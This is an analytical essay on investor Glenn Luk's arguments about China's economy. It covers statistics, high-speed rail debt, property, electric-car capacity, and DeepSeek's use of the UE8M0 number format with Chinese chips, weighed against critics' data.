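# Glenn Luk on the US–China AI race and Western accounts of China

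## Who Glenn Luk is and what Luk disputes in Western accounts of China

Glenn Luk is an American investor and company founder who writes about China's economy and technology, chiefly on X and Bluesky and in the Substack newsletter *reading, writing & investing*. Luk argues that Western commentators keep underrating China because they judge it by headline figures and unchecked assumptions. Luk applies this argument to artificial intelligence as well, and is optimistic about Chinese chips and AI models.

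Much of the argument about Chinese AI concerns compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's compute through export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Chinese developers have meanwhile released many of their systems as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

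Luk came to these subjects through finance. In the early 2000s Luk spent three years at Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong, working mostly on mergers and acquisitions for state-owned oil, gas and power companies, when Chinese state-owned energy companies were beginning to buy abroad. In 2004 Luk moved to New York to join the technology group of Investcorp, a Bahrain-based private equity firm, and stayed for nearly a decade. In 2014 Luk and some friends started a company around the Healthcare.com domain to help Americans understand and buy health insurance. Since then Luk has backed internet, education and blockchain companies and written about China. Reletter's *Mental models for business, investing and economic development*, a directory entry for Luk's newsletter, records 133 issues, including a long series on local government debt and on the belief that China invests too much and consumes too little.

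The fullest account of Luk's thinking is a ninety-minute interview from April 2024 on Manifold, the podcast of Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. Hsu is a friendly interviewer. He opens by complaining of a "propagandized narrative" about East Asia, later calls the writers in *Foreign Affairs* and *The Economist* badly miscalibrated on China, and several times makes Luk's next argument for him. He comes closest to objecting when he asks whether the high-speed rail network will need more government money. Most of Luk's answers went unchallenged, so the opposing case has to come from other sources.

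Luk's method comes from private equity, where a buyer who misreads a company loses money. Luk first forms a broad view, then looks for a sector whose accounts and operating data can be inspected. Luk reads these in Chinese to check whether the physical quantities agree with the financial ones and how both feed into the national figures. Luk did this most thoroughly with high-speed rail, after starting out sceptical of it. Luk told Hsu that economists live in "a world of numbers and theories", and that China is too large and complicated to be understood through a handful of high-level metrics.

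### The system that cannot scale

As a young banker in Hong Kong, Luk read books and articles predicting that bad loans to state companies would bring China down, but Luk saw something different on the ground. Luk thought the predictions relied on a picture of China as a "delayed Soviet Union", a system that its inefficiencies would eventually undermine. This view is an early form of the collapse narrative, the claim that debt, waste or political rigidity will soon bring down China's economy or government.

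Luk answers that the system keeps changing. In the 1990s China was short of electricity, and officials experimented with Western-style reform by partly privatising power producers such as Huaneng and Datang and exploring whether to break up and privatise the grid. They slowed down after the American energy trader Enron failed in 2001. The wider economy, in Luk's account, relied on export manufacturing in the 2000s, turned to property and infrastructure after the 2008 financial crisis, and has since been moving towards advanced manufacturing. Luk adds that China has always had too many people for its land and resources, the reverse of the American problem, so it could not have grown by copying American policy.

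This is a fairly strong reply to the collapse narrative, since people have been predicting collapse for more than twenty years. It is a weaker reply to the stagnation narrative, the more modest claim that China's growth has slowed for good and its catch-up with rich countries is ending. The economist Adam Posen made a political case for stagnation in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. According to the historian Adam Tooze, in *Whither China?*, Posen holds that China is suffering a fate that no authoritarian regime eventually escapes, an argument based on property rights, trust and the ability of rulers to bind themselves. Michael Pettis, an economist who has criticised Posen's reasoning, is pessimistic for other reasons. Pettis, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), traced China's low consumption to a growth model in which hidden transfers from households subsidise investment. Neither argument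 depends on the Soviet comparison. Both allow for decades of fast growth before the trouble starts, so a good record up to now does not refute them.

Luk's account of Western opinion is also a little too uniform, because some Western observers have overrated China too. In the opening part of the same series, Foreign Policy's *Whither China?*, Tooze recalled that China had once mostly inspired awe, and that the mood had turned negative within about eighteen months.

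### Copying and learning by doing

At Investcorp, Luk encountered the belief that Chinese firms can only copy. Around 2005 the group had invested in a Texas telecoms software company, and people in meetings began to talk about Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker. They already had security concerns about Huawei, and they assumed it would never catch up because they associated it with copying code from its American rival Cisco. By Luk's account, Huawei was late to 3G mobile networks, had more or less caught up by 4G, and took the lead in 5G.

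Luk explains this through learning by doing, in which people gain skill through production itself, so copying and manufacturing can lead to innovation. A firm starts by making products to someone else's design, often for very little money. To copy a product, the firm's engineers have to take it apart and work out how to make each piece, and they later use those skills in their own designs. Experienced workers train new ones, and suppliers cluster around the factories. Over the years, these skills and suppliers become a large asset that trade statistics do not record, so an economist who looks only at trade flows sees just a country doing cheap assembly.

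Luk says that manufacturing skills pass from mentor to apprentice, and that American companies stopped training the next generation at home when they moved production to Korea and Taiwan, and later to China. Dan Wang makes a similar point in the book *Breakneck*. In a passage that the newsletter Programmable Mutter quotes, Wang calls the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen a "community of engineering practice" and says that Silicon Valley was one too until it lost its manufacturing workforce.

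The other half of Luk's explanation is education. The workers who built China's export factories, and then its housing, mostly had no higher education. By 2024, Luk said, some 10 to 11 million people with college or vocational qualifications were entering the workforce each year, and companies such as the electric-car maker BYD were hiring graduates by the tens of thousands. Luk's estimate that 95 percent or more of the large mid-1980s birth cohort never went to college looks too high, because that cohort reached college age around 2003 and China's official enrolment rate had already passed 15 percent in 2002. The workforce has become better educated, but less abruptly than Luk's figure implies.

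The Fudan Development Institute's *Demystifing China's Manufacturing Success*, a commentary from Shanghai, supports the link between education and technology. It notes that Japan in the 1970s and South Korea in the 1990s were approaching half of American GDP per head when they became industrial powers, while China has reached the technological frontier in many sectors at less than 16 percent. It explains this partly by China's size. A very large country that educates its people well will have many engineers even while the average citizen is still fairly poor.

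Luk and Hsu are less fair to economists. Hsu says that economists' models treat technology as "exogenous", arriving from outside. But Econlib, in a discussion of Wang's book, points out that economists have long valued tacit knowledge and that Kenneth Arrow wrote about learning by doing. In Arrow's 1962 model, productivity rises with accumulated investment because each new machine gives people something to learn from. Luk's contribution is to apply this old idea to Chinese companies that Western investors had dismissed.

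Huawei is a good example for Luk, but factory experience explains only part of its success. In 1999, according to MacroPolo (2018), China's premier Zhu Rongji was still asking the operator China Unicom to consider a standard that the American company Qualcomm had promoted for second-generation networks. Two decades later, Chinese companies were competing to shape the standards. One of Huawei's strengths in 5G was polar codes, a method the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan invented for correcting errors in noisy signals. According to Android Central's *How the U.S. missed its chance to own the tech*, Arıkan did not think the theory was practical, but Huawei did and developed it, and also recruited in Ottawa after the Canadian equipment maker Nortel collapsed in 2009. A patent search by ABI Research found that Huawei held about 23 percent of granted polar-code patents and that Qualcomm was ahead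 in applications, though ABI called its results only indicative.

So Huawei did much more than copy, which is Luk's main point. But it also got ahead by taking up foreign research and hiring foreign-trained engineers, and learning by doing explains at most why it used them so well. In April 2024, Luk said that the same thing was "potentially" happening in chips. But Huawei climbed from 3G to 5G while it could still buy foreign chips and components, and export controls are meant to cut off that access.

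### Whether the statistics are invented

Luk takes a middle position on China's official statistics, describing the country's statisticians as "bean counters" who count real things, sometimes count the wrong ones, and often have to revise. GDP in any country is an approximation that combines dozens of separate series. China also started from a communist system of accounts and was slow to adopt newer international standards, so for years its figures left out some economic activity, especially in services.

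Good evidence supports this. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that statisticians had to raise the share of services in China's GDP by 30 percent in 2004, and judged that official figures almost certainly still understated output. Zhang and Zhu (2013), in *Poor Economic Statistics Fuel China's Low Consumption Myth*, put consumption at 60 to 65 percent of GDP, against an official 48 percent, and attributed the gap to faulty household surveys. These errors made China's economy look smaller or its consumption weaker, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of making the numbers look better.

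Luk's cross-checking argument also has an academic parallel. Carsten Holz (2015), a Hong Kong economist who has studied Chinese data for many years, found abundant evidence that local officials falsify figures. But Holz also cited an energy specialist's view that the five companies generating half of China's electricity could hardly have faked their 2012 data. Smaller producers might have done so for a time, but somebody would eventually have to reconcile the false numbers with fuel, electricity and financial accounts.

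Analysts interviewed by Fortune (2024) thought local falsification probably does more damage than orders from Beijing, and noted that promotion depends on local growth. The provinces' GDP figures used to add up to more than the national total, and the excess grew from 1.97 trillion yuan in 2009 to 4.8 trillion in 2014, according to Chris Russell (2016). In Pekingnology's *Senior statistician explains China's GDP accounting*, a Chinese official explains that the national bureau never summed the provincial figures; it separately added up the output of industries. The gap is therefore evidence that the provincial numbers were bad and that the national bureau did not simply accept them.

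Luk does concede that the headline growth rate shows signs of smoothing. The government may smooth the economy itself, by applying stimulus and withdrawing it, or the statisticians may adjust the GDP deflator, the measure of inflation that converts growth in money terms into real growth:

real growth = (1 + nominal growth) ÷ (1 + inflation) − 1

If nominal growth is 6 percent and inflation is 2 percent, real growth is 3.9 percent. If statisticians record inflation as 1 percent instead, real growth comes out at almost 5 percent, without anyone falsifying production figures. Dan Wang, an economist at Hang Seng Bank China (not the Dan Wang who wrote *Breakneck*), likewise told Fortune that the statistics bureau has a history of smoothing its data.

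This concession weakens Luk's case more than the interview suggests, because a deflator set too low in bad years would hide the kind of slowdown that the stagnation narrative predicts. The research firm Rhodium Group (2019) complained that China's GDP data "simply has not moved" since 2015, although official output statistics showed large shifts in the economy. Slashdot's *The Growing Problem With China's Unreliable Numbers*, a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2025, reports that fixed-asset investment was shrinking and property investment had been falling since 2022, while the investment component of official GDP showed no sign of decline. The International Monetary Fund gave China's national accounts a C grade in 2024, the same as India's and below Vietnam's.

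None of these critics says that Beijing makes everything up. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is not sympathetic to Beijing, concluded that China's statistics are less reliable than American or European ones and blamed deficiencies in how officials gather, measure and present them. Luk is right to reject the cruder charge of wholesale fabrication, but the critics seem to have the stronger case on the narrower question of whether published growth figures can be trusted in a downturn.

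### One country, many economies

Luk's last complaint is that nearly everyone, "99 percent of people" by Luk's loose estimate, has a single picture of a country of 1.4 billion. Luk wants them to break China down by region, industry and class. For instance, it helps explain why older Chinese people spend so little that about 85 percent of them, by Luk's figure, were farmers whose habits formed over decades of poverty.

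Luk applies the warning to personal contacts too. In April 2024 Luk thought that China's economic gloom was felt mostly by the richest 5 to 10 percent, who had lost money on shares and second homes, while the incomes of farmers and manual workers had held up relatively well. Luk's own acquaintances belong to that richer group, and Luk spoke of having to remember that they don't represent all of China. This caution is sensible and applies equally to Western reporters whose sources are mostly professionals in Beijing and Shanghai. But the claim about who was suffering needs figures to support it, and Luk offered none in the interview.

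### How far one sector can carry the argument

Luk's method works best against sweeping claims. One state company with sound accounts is enough to disprove the claim that Chinese state companies cannot invest sensibly. Showing that Chinese investment is sound in general would take much more evidence, and Luk did not choose rail at random. Luk has always liked trains, and China Railway publishes accounts because it sells bonds to the public. A borrower that opens its books to investors may well be in better shape than one that does not. Even Luk's reading of rail is open to dispute. Lu Dadao, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues in Pekingnology's *China massively overbuilt high-speed rail, says leading economic geographer* that the network is oversized and underused.

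The method also depends on detailed data, which has become scarcer. According to Slashdot's summary, China's statistics bureau in 2018 stopped publishing the breakdown of fixed-asset investment by sector, and in 2021 it dropped a price series. Anyone repeating Luk's exercise across twenty industries would now have less data than Luk had when the railway's accounts first appeared.

Some of the most serious worries about China cannot be tested one sector at a time. Each industry might have a reasonable case for expanding, but together they might still produce more than Chinese households and foreign buyers will buy. Debt raises a similar difficulty. In the Carnegie Endowment article, Pettis replies that if Zhang and Zhu are right that much of what statisticians call investment is really consumption, then the country owes the same amount of money with less investment to show for it.

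## Rail, property and electric cars as tests of the collapse narrative

High-speed rail, Luk's main case study, is a good test of the collapse narrative because critics often treat it as the worst example of Chinese overinvestment. They say officials borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to lay track through thinly populated areas because construction raises GDP, and that the debt will eventually come due. Luk bases his answer on the accounts of China Railway, the state company that runs the passenger and freight networks.

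On Manifold in April 2024, Luk said use of the lines was lowest around 2015 and 2016, just after a large batch of track opened, and then improved until 2019. After the pandemic, ridership recovered to about 92 or 93 percent of the level implied by the earlier trend. Luk also thought critics had overlooked some of the income. Railways such as Hong Kong's rent station space to shops, restaurants and advertisers, and he said China Railway does the same.

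China Railway deliberately keeps fares low. In Luk's account, it sets them high enough to pay off its debts, at interest of 3 to 4 percent, but not to earn a return for the state as owner. A ticket from Beijing to Tianjin cost 58 yuan when the line opened and about the same in 2024, although household incomes had risen three- or fourfold. Luk concluded that the existing network was largely self-sufficient and that only new lines needed new debt.

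### How heavily passengers use the lines

Zhao Jian of Beijing Jiaotong University had made the opposite case in *What's Not Great About China's High-Speed Rail?* in January 2019. Zhao relied on transportation density, the passenger-kilometres that a line carries in a year divided by its length. The Chinese average was 17 million, against 34 million in Japan. The Beijing–Shanghai line reached 48 million, but the line from Lanzhou to Urumqi in the far west had only 2.3 million, or about 6,300 passengers a day passing an average point on the line.

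A rough sum shows what these densities mean in money:

fare income per kilometre of line = transportation density × fare per passenger-kilometre

The Beijing–Tianjin fare is about half a yuan per kilometre. At that price, the Lanzhou–Urumqi line would have earned a little over 1 million yuan per kilometre a year. Luk puts maintenance at 1.8 to 2.3 million, so fares would not have covered it, let alone staff, electricity and interest. The average line would have earned about 8.5 million. If it cost 200 million yuan per kilometre to build and half of that was borrowed at 3.5 percent, interest and maintenance would have taken about 5.5 million, leaving about 3 million for running the trains.

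Zhao's Chinese densities, however, appear to date from 2015, about when Luk says use was at its lowest. They reflect a network with a lot of new track and few established passengers. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Growth since 2015 may well have made the average line financially sound, while the emptiest lines would have needed several times their traffic to cover their costs.

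Lu Dadao's June 2025 critique, which Pekingnology translated, is about planning as much as traffic. Lu accepts high-speed lines between the largest cities, or along a string of cities with more than a million people each, but objects to the official aim of connecting all 293 of China's prefecture-level cities. Lu estimates that a line built for 350 kilometres an hour cost about 200 million yuan per kilometre on the eastern plains and as much as 400 to 500 million in the south-western mountains, and that a conventional line cost 50 to 60 percent as much.

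Three months later, the transport blogger JRUrbaneNetwork (2025) replied in *Is China's High Speed Railway System Massively Overbuilt*, pointing out that Lu never settles on a definition of high-speed rail. Many lines in the official total run at 200 to 250 kilometres an hour and carry regional trains, and some can take freight. For instance, two apparently duplicate lines between Fuzhou and Xiamen serve different purposes. The blogger also recalled that Lu suggested in 2006 that the Beijing–Shanghai line, now one of the busiest and most profitable in the world, could wait until after 2030.

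JRUrbaneNetwork's article is a good reply on definitions and on Lu's record as a forecaster. But JRUrbaneNetwork agrees that not every city needs a high-speed line, and leaves Lu's financial arguments for a possible second article.

The critics have a weaker case on freight. Zhao argued that spending on high-speed track had left too little for ordinary railways, whose share of freight fell from 50 percent in 2005 to 17.1 percent in 2016. In Caixin's *Do We Really Need to Be Worried About China’s Rail Network?*, Zuo Dajie, a transport specialist at Southwest Jiaotong University, pointed instead to slow freight trains and to competition from lorries, which could deliver from door to door. Freight trains averaged only 35.6 kilometres an hour in 2014, partly because they had to pull over for passenger trains. New passenger lines reduce these delays by taking passenger trains off the old track.

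In a 2019 study, the World Bank estimated the economic return of China's high-speed rail network at 8 percent as of 2015, a respectable figure for a year of low use. Luk trusts the Bank because it lent money for several of the lines and could inspect their books, though a lender also has some interest in finding that its projects worked. More importantly, an economic return includes benefits such as passengers' saved time, which support Luk's view that the railway is worth more to China than its profits suggest but which China Railway cannot use to pay bondholders.

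### Whether China Railway can carry its debt

Luk told Hsu that China Railway generates "something like 200 billion of revenue and 70 billion of EBITDA" (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Luk did not name a currency but must have meant dollars, because the company's 2024 revenue was 1,283 billion yuan. That revenue was $182 billion, and EBITDA was about $58 billion, at about seven yuan to the dollar, the rate in Xinhua's *China Railway's transport revenue tops 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2026). Luk's revenue figure is a reasonable rounding, but the EBITDA figure is about a fifth too high. Both figures include freight, so they cannot show that high-speed rail covers its own costs.

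| China Railway in 2024 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 35 |
| Finance costs, mainly interest | 164 |
| Depreciation | 207 |
| EBITDA (the sum of the three) | 406 |
| Cash from operations | 394 |
| Interest and dividends paid in cash | 128 |
| Loans and bonds outstanding at year-end | 5,121 |

China Railway's EBITDA was about 2.5 times its finance costs. After subtracting depreciation, which is a real cost because the company must replace trains and track, earnings were only 1.2 times finance costs. The company could therefore pay its interest, but with little left over. Finance costs were 3.2 percent of its debt, within Luk's range of 3 to 4 percent.

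Repaying the principal is much harder. After paying interest and dividends, China Railway had 266 billion yuan left from its operating cash. At that level, it would have needed about 19 years to clear its debt if it had stopped building and replaced nothing, or about 87 years if it had stopped building but spent as much on replacements as it charged for depreciation. It borrowed 782 billion yuan that year and repaid 768 billion. Luk is too generous when he describes fares as paying off the debt, because they cover the interest while China Railway replaces old loans with new ones.

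China Railway's debt does not look like the start of a collapse. Its total liabilities rose only from 5.28 trillion yuan in September 2018 to about 6.25 trillion in mid-2026, while the high-speed network grew by roughly two-thirds. Refinancing has also become much cheaper. China Railway paid 5.10 percent on a ten-year bond in January 2018 and 1.79 percent on one in August 2026. Its finance costs in the first quarter of 2026 were 9 percent lower than a year earlier.

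The accounts also support Luk's point about income from outside transport. Working back from Xinhua's growth rate gives transport revenue of about 990 billion yuan in 2024, against costs of 1,053 billion, a loss of some 64 billion. Other businesses earned about 95 billion more than they cost. Luk criticised an unnamed "famous Chinese economist" for leaving out the railway's real estate business. Zhao's article has a similar gap, because it compares passenger revenue alone with the whole company's debts. But the summary accounts do not separate station rents from China Railway's other businesses, so they do not show how much of the 95 billion comes from the property model Luk describes.

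Luk told Hsu that the existing network would not need cash from the government, but his answer leaves out a good deal of public money. China Railway took in 177 billion yuan of new capital in 2024, slightly more than the gap between its capital spending and the cash it had left after paying interest. Much of this presumably came from central and local government and paid for new lines. When a province borrows to buy its share of a line, China Railway records the money as equity, and the debt appears only in the province's books. Zhao cited estimates that all the debts together could reach 18.29 trillion yuan, more than three times China Railway's liabilities at the time, but did not explain how the estimates were made.

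Construction has also continued. Railway investment reached a record 901.5 billion yuan in 2025, and China opened 2,862 kilometres of high-speed track, according to Caixin's *Energy Insider* (2026). Investment rose another 2.1 percent in the first half of 2026 (Xinhua, *China's Railway Fixed-asset Investment Up 2.1 Pct in First Half*, 2026). Lu, by contrast, wrote that the government had pulled an "emergency brake" in March 2022 and that work on longer lines had all but stopped. The best routes already have lines, so the next ones will probably attract fewer passengers. Wong's *China's High-Speed Rail*, in Asia Sentinel, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that China has built more than it needs today and that planners expect the extra lines to pay off eventually.

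### Property and the people who paid for the slump

Luk is less enthusiastic about property, calling it and infrastructure "necessary evils" with low returns. China had to house an enormous population on limited land, and Luk thinks the waste came mostly from building in the wrong places. Local governments across the country raised money by selling leases on land. Luk says this suited Shanghai but not Guizhou, a poor inland province that ended up with too many homes. The largest cities had too few, because their governments did not want to provide services for more migrants.

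This explanation is plausible, but it excuses less than Luk suggests. A spare flat in Guizhou doesn't help someone who needs housing in Shanghai, so a misplaced building wastes as much money as a surplus one. The distinction matters more for the future, since builders could recover by moving to cities that are short of housing. Luk offered no vacancy or construction figures to show that the national total was about right.

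Luk makes a similar argument about infrastructure. He says Beijing spread it across the country "peanut butter style", making rich regions subsidise poor ones and accepting slower growth. On this view a little-used western railway is partly regional aid, which is a fair reason to build one. But accepting this argument also means accepting much of what Zhao and Lu say about the financial return.

In 2024, Luk believed that the richest 5 to 10 percent had borne most of the slump and that Beijing had intended this. Luk thought the government had protected farmers and manual workers by keeping them employed, and was betting that richer households would eventually accept their losses and start spending again. Luk also took the lack of a large stimulus as a sign that things were "going okay".

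By 2025 that bet had not clearly succeeded. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' annual report, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), the economy grew by 5.0 percent. Consumption contributed 2.6 percentage points, investment 0.8 and net exports 1.6. Net exports thus accounted for almost a third of growth, and quarterly growth slowed from 5.4 percent in the first quarter to 4.5 percent in the fourth. The bureau also described the year's economic policy as more active, so the reassuring sign Luk had pointed to was gone. These figures don't show which households suffered most, but a long fall in construction puts manual workers out of work, and Luk says little about them.

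### A fivefold increase in electric-car capacity

Luk's boldest forecast in the interview concerns electric cars. Responding to Western officials' complaints of Chinese overcapacity, Luk said China needed five times as much capacity. Luk gave two time spans, first "over the next 15 years" and then "till 2033", and added that China would have to install the equivalent of South Korea's car output every year. Fivefold growth means about 11 percent a year over 15 years, or about 20 percent a year if the deadline is 2033.

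The South Korean comparison fits the earlier date. China made about 9.5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2023, and South Korea makes about 4 million vehicles of all kinds a year. Adding 4 million a year for nine or ten years would bring China to almost 50 million, more than half of the roughly 90 million vehicles made worldwide each year. If Chinese buyers took them all and kept each for 15 years, China would have about 700 million cars, or one for every two people. Luk had said earlier in the same interview that China has too little room for everyone to own a car. The forecast seems to require either that China export a very large number of cars or that it have room for more of them than Luk had suggested.

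Output has grown nearly as fast as Luk's schedule requires, passing 16 million vehicles in 2025, but profits are weak. In May 2025 BYD cut the prices of some models by as much as a third, and the next month officials summoned carmakers and told them to stop undercutting one another. Unless demand catches up soon, this price war counts against Luk's statement that the industry had no overcapacity in 2024. It does not refute Luk's long-term forecast, because price cuts can reflect falling costs and a young industry may need spare capacity for later growth. The Asia Global Institute's *China is innovative. Its economy is a mess. Which will win out?* (2026) quotes a June 2026 report in *The Economist* that listed weakening demand for Chinese electric cars among the strains on China's new growth model.

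The trouble extends beyond cars. China's larger industrial companies expanded capacity much faster than sales in 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Profit of Industrial Enterprises above the Designated Size in 2025* reports that their assets grew by 4.3 percent that year, while their revenue grew by 1.1 percent and profits by 0.6 percent.

### Slow growth without a collapse

The economist Noah Smith sets out the case for stagnation in Noahpinion's *The end of an era for China's economy*, an essay on the death of Zhu Rongji, the former premier. Smith expects no collapse and credits Xi Jinping's government with serious efforts to replace catch-up growth with innovation. Official growth has nevertheless fallen to 5 percent, less than half its rate in Zhu's time, and some independent estimates put it at 2 or 3 percent. Some slowing is normal, since China is now about five times richer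 than when Zhu left office in 2003. Smith's larger worry is total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and extra capital cannot explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 5 percent, capital by 7 percent and the workforce not at all, and capital's share is one half. Productivity then grows by 1.5 percent. If output really grew by only 3 percent, productivity would be falling by 0.5 percent. Small errors in the national accounts can therefore change the conclusion, which is one reason economists still disagree about the 2010s. Smith reports that the Penn World Tables, an international database, recently changed its assumptions and now shows growth of more than 2 percent a year for that decade. The Conference Board and Brandt and colleagues estimate about 1 percent. Smith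 says everyone agrees that productivity growth has slowed over time and that Xi's industrial policy has not yet revived it.

Productivity growth is a harder test for Luk than the railway's debt. A little-used rail line adds a lot to China's capital but little to its output, so it lowers productivity growth even if China Railway never misses a payment. Luk's theory of learning by doing also implies that productivity should improve as workers become more skilled. Luk could reply that the national average hides this improvement, and Smith's description of a "two-speed" economy would partly support that. Smith writes that Chinese high-tech manufacturing is increasingly the envy of the world, while the broader economy is still stuck in the aftermath of the property bust.

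Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist, explains why the two conditions can persist together. As the Asia Global Institute recounts, Ang wrote in 2024 of "China's Economic Paradox", a technology boom alongside a slump and a local-government debt crisis. Ang traces the paradox to officials' incentives, because Xi's priorities reward them for promoting high technology and give them less reason to revive construction and property. But the old economy still supports the new one, and Ang warns that if the old economy shrinks too quickly, it will hold back the industries meant to replace it. For example, a city that sells less land has less to spend on subsidies, and a family whose flat has lost value may put off buying an electric car.

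Ang's argument also goes against the idea that China has already peaked, and so partly supports Luk. Hsu himself had called the shift from property to advanced manufacturing a gamble, and Luk agreed that the transition would take time. Luk and Ang differ mainly over the old economy, which Ang thinks Beijing should be supporting. Luk treats its decline as a manageable loss, borne largely by people who can afford it.

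The best evidence against collapse also fits the stagnation narrative quite well. Investors who lend to China Railway for ten years at 1.79 percent expect to get their money back, but they may also accept such a low rate because they see few better uses for their money in a slow economy with weak inflation. Japan borrowed on similar terms for decades after its own property crash, without collapsing or returning to fast growth.

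## DeepSeek, Huawei and Luk's view of Chinese AI

On 24 August 2025 Luk posted a 22-part thread about Chinese AI on X, from the account @GlennLuk. It concerned DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's low-cost models had alarmed investors that January, when Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value in a day. Luk had speculated at the time that DeepSeek's most important effect might be closer work with Huawei and other chip designers. In the thread he recalled this and offered what he saw as the first direct evidence for it, a number format called UE8M0.

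DeepSeek had released its V3.1 model a few days earlier. In a comment pinned under the announcement, DeepSeek said it had designed "UE8M0 FP8" for Chinese-made chips that were about to come out, according to Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025). The comment didn't name a chipmaker, but investors rushed to buy Chinese chip shares. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose 20 percent in one day, the most the exchange allows, and another 11 percent the next, according to *The Real DeepSeek Moment Just Arrived*, an Interconnected article by the technology investor Kevin Xu. Trivium thought the markets had misunderstood the comment.

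Chip designers have to choose number formats long before a chip goes on sale, and model developers gain little from a format that the available chips handle slowly, so both benefit from agreeing early. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, but the Ascend 910C cannot directly process FP8, the family of 8-bit formats in which DeepSeek trains its models. The models must first be converted to 8-bit integers to run on the 910C, as Cunningham (2026) explains in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek has also had to work around Nvidia's designs. Nvidia's Hopper chips keep only 13 or 14 binary places when they add up FP8 products, so DeepSeek moved V3's running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026).

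Xu's article makes a similar argument to Luk's and takes it further. Chinese chip designers had been trying to match Nvidia's latest inventions with worse manufacturing tools. Xu thought they could now aim to run DeepSeek's next model well, a clearer and easier target. If that worked, less advanced Chinese factories might be good enough, and a complete Chinese supply of chips and models could eventually compete with the American one abroad.

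In 2025, Luk also criticized Western reporting on DeepSeek, including that of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Its *DeepSeek Debates* argued that V3's famous $6 million cost covered only the chip time for one training run, and that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The $500 million is an estimate, but SemiAnalysis is right that the $6 million leaves out development work. DeepSeek took months to develop one of V3's main innovations, which also used a lot of chip time. V3 could still have been cheap to train, so the two figures conflict less than the argument over them suggests.

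Luk also dismissed reports that Huawei's chips were holding DeepSeek back. The Standard's *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* attributes the report of a delay to the *Financial Times*. Particle News' *DeepSeek Releases V3.1, Tunes FP8 Format for Forthcoming Chinese AI Chips* adds that DeepSeek reportedly struggled to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, went back to Nvidia's H20 for training, and kept testing Ascend for running finished models. Luk had less reason to reject this story than the thread implies, because DeepSeek still worked closely with Huawei on the failed attempt, and under his own theory of learning by doing, engineers improve through early failures.

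### How UE8M0 works

AI models consist largely of long lists of numbers, and storing each in 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory and computing time. The drawback is a narrow range. In the usual FP8 format, one bit holds the sign, four hold the exponent and three hold the fraction, and the largest possible value is 448. Developers therefore divide the numbers into blocks and give each block a shared scale:

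actual value = shared scale × stored 8-bit number

UE8M0 is a format for the scale. The name stands for unsigned, eight exponent bits and no fraction ("mantissa") bits, so the scale can only be a power of two. Suppose a block contains 7,680, 1,500 and −88. Dividing 7,680 by 448 gives about 17.1, so the scale must be at least that large, and the next power of two is 32.

| Original | Divided by 32 | Stored in FP8 | Recovered |
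|---|---|---|---|
| 7,680 | 240 | 240 | 7,680 |
| 1,500 | 46.875 | 48 | 1,536 |
| −88 | −2.75 | −2.75 | −88 |

The second number comes back slightly wrong, because FP8 has no value between 44 and 48. Recovering it takes very little computation, because multiplying by 32, or 2⁵, changes only the exponent. The stored 48 is 1.5 × 2⁵, so the result is 1.5 × 2¹⁰, or 1,536. Stillwater Supercomputing's *E8M0* describes this step as a bit shift, which takes less computation than the multiplication it replaces. The 8-bit scale also takes little space. A block of 32 numbers with its scale takes 264 bits, or 8.25 bits per number, compared with 9 bits per number for a 32-bit scale.

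### An open standard that Nvidia helped write

UE8M0 is not a Chinese invention. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defined the same scale, under the name E8M0, two years before DeepSeek's comment. The group worked for AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and published the specification as an open standard that any company can use.

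Luk wrote in the thread that Nvidia "does not (yet) support" UE8M0, which was wrong for Nvidia's newest chips. Two months earlier, *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) had described how Nvidia's Blackwell generation handles these scales in hardware. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, belongs to the older Hopper generation, which does not. Luk's statement was roughly true of the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek could legally buy.

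DeepSeek's documents also connect the format with Nvidia. In its notes on V3.1, DeepSeek says it used the format for "compatibility with microscaling data formats", the family in the open standard. DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for multiplying large tables of numbers, requires UE8M0 scales on Blackwell and 32-bit scales on Hopper. Nvidia began hosting V3.1 two days after Luk's thread and listed UE8M0 among the model's features (NVIDIA, 2025). A reader of Interconnected pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from the same month, relied heavily on MXFP4, a 4-bit format that uses the same kind of scale.

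The comment is therefore fair evidence of cooperation. DeepSeek and the Chinese chip designers could each have followed the open standard without talking to one another, but DeepSeek seems to have known what unreleased chips would support. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) described it much as Luk did, as a clear example of designing a model for particular hardware. Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950, did support FP8.

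UE8M0 is much weaker evidence for a wider split between Chinese and Western technology, since Western companies wrote the standard and DeepSeek adopted it. Luk had raised the possibility of such a split in April 2024, when he told Hsu that the dispute over 5G coding methods, in which Huawei backed polar codes, foreshadowed separate standards. That dispute was a more promising example than UE8M0, but it ended in a compromise. In 2016 the international standards body chose polar codes for control signals and a rival method, which Qualcomm favoured, for data. 5G phones in both China and the United States use the two methods together.

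If number formats do diverge, Nvidia may be the one to leave the common standard. It has its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and in August 2026 it published a DeepSeek model converted to that format, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-NVFP4* (2026). The conversion also shows that format differences are fairly easy to overcome.

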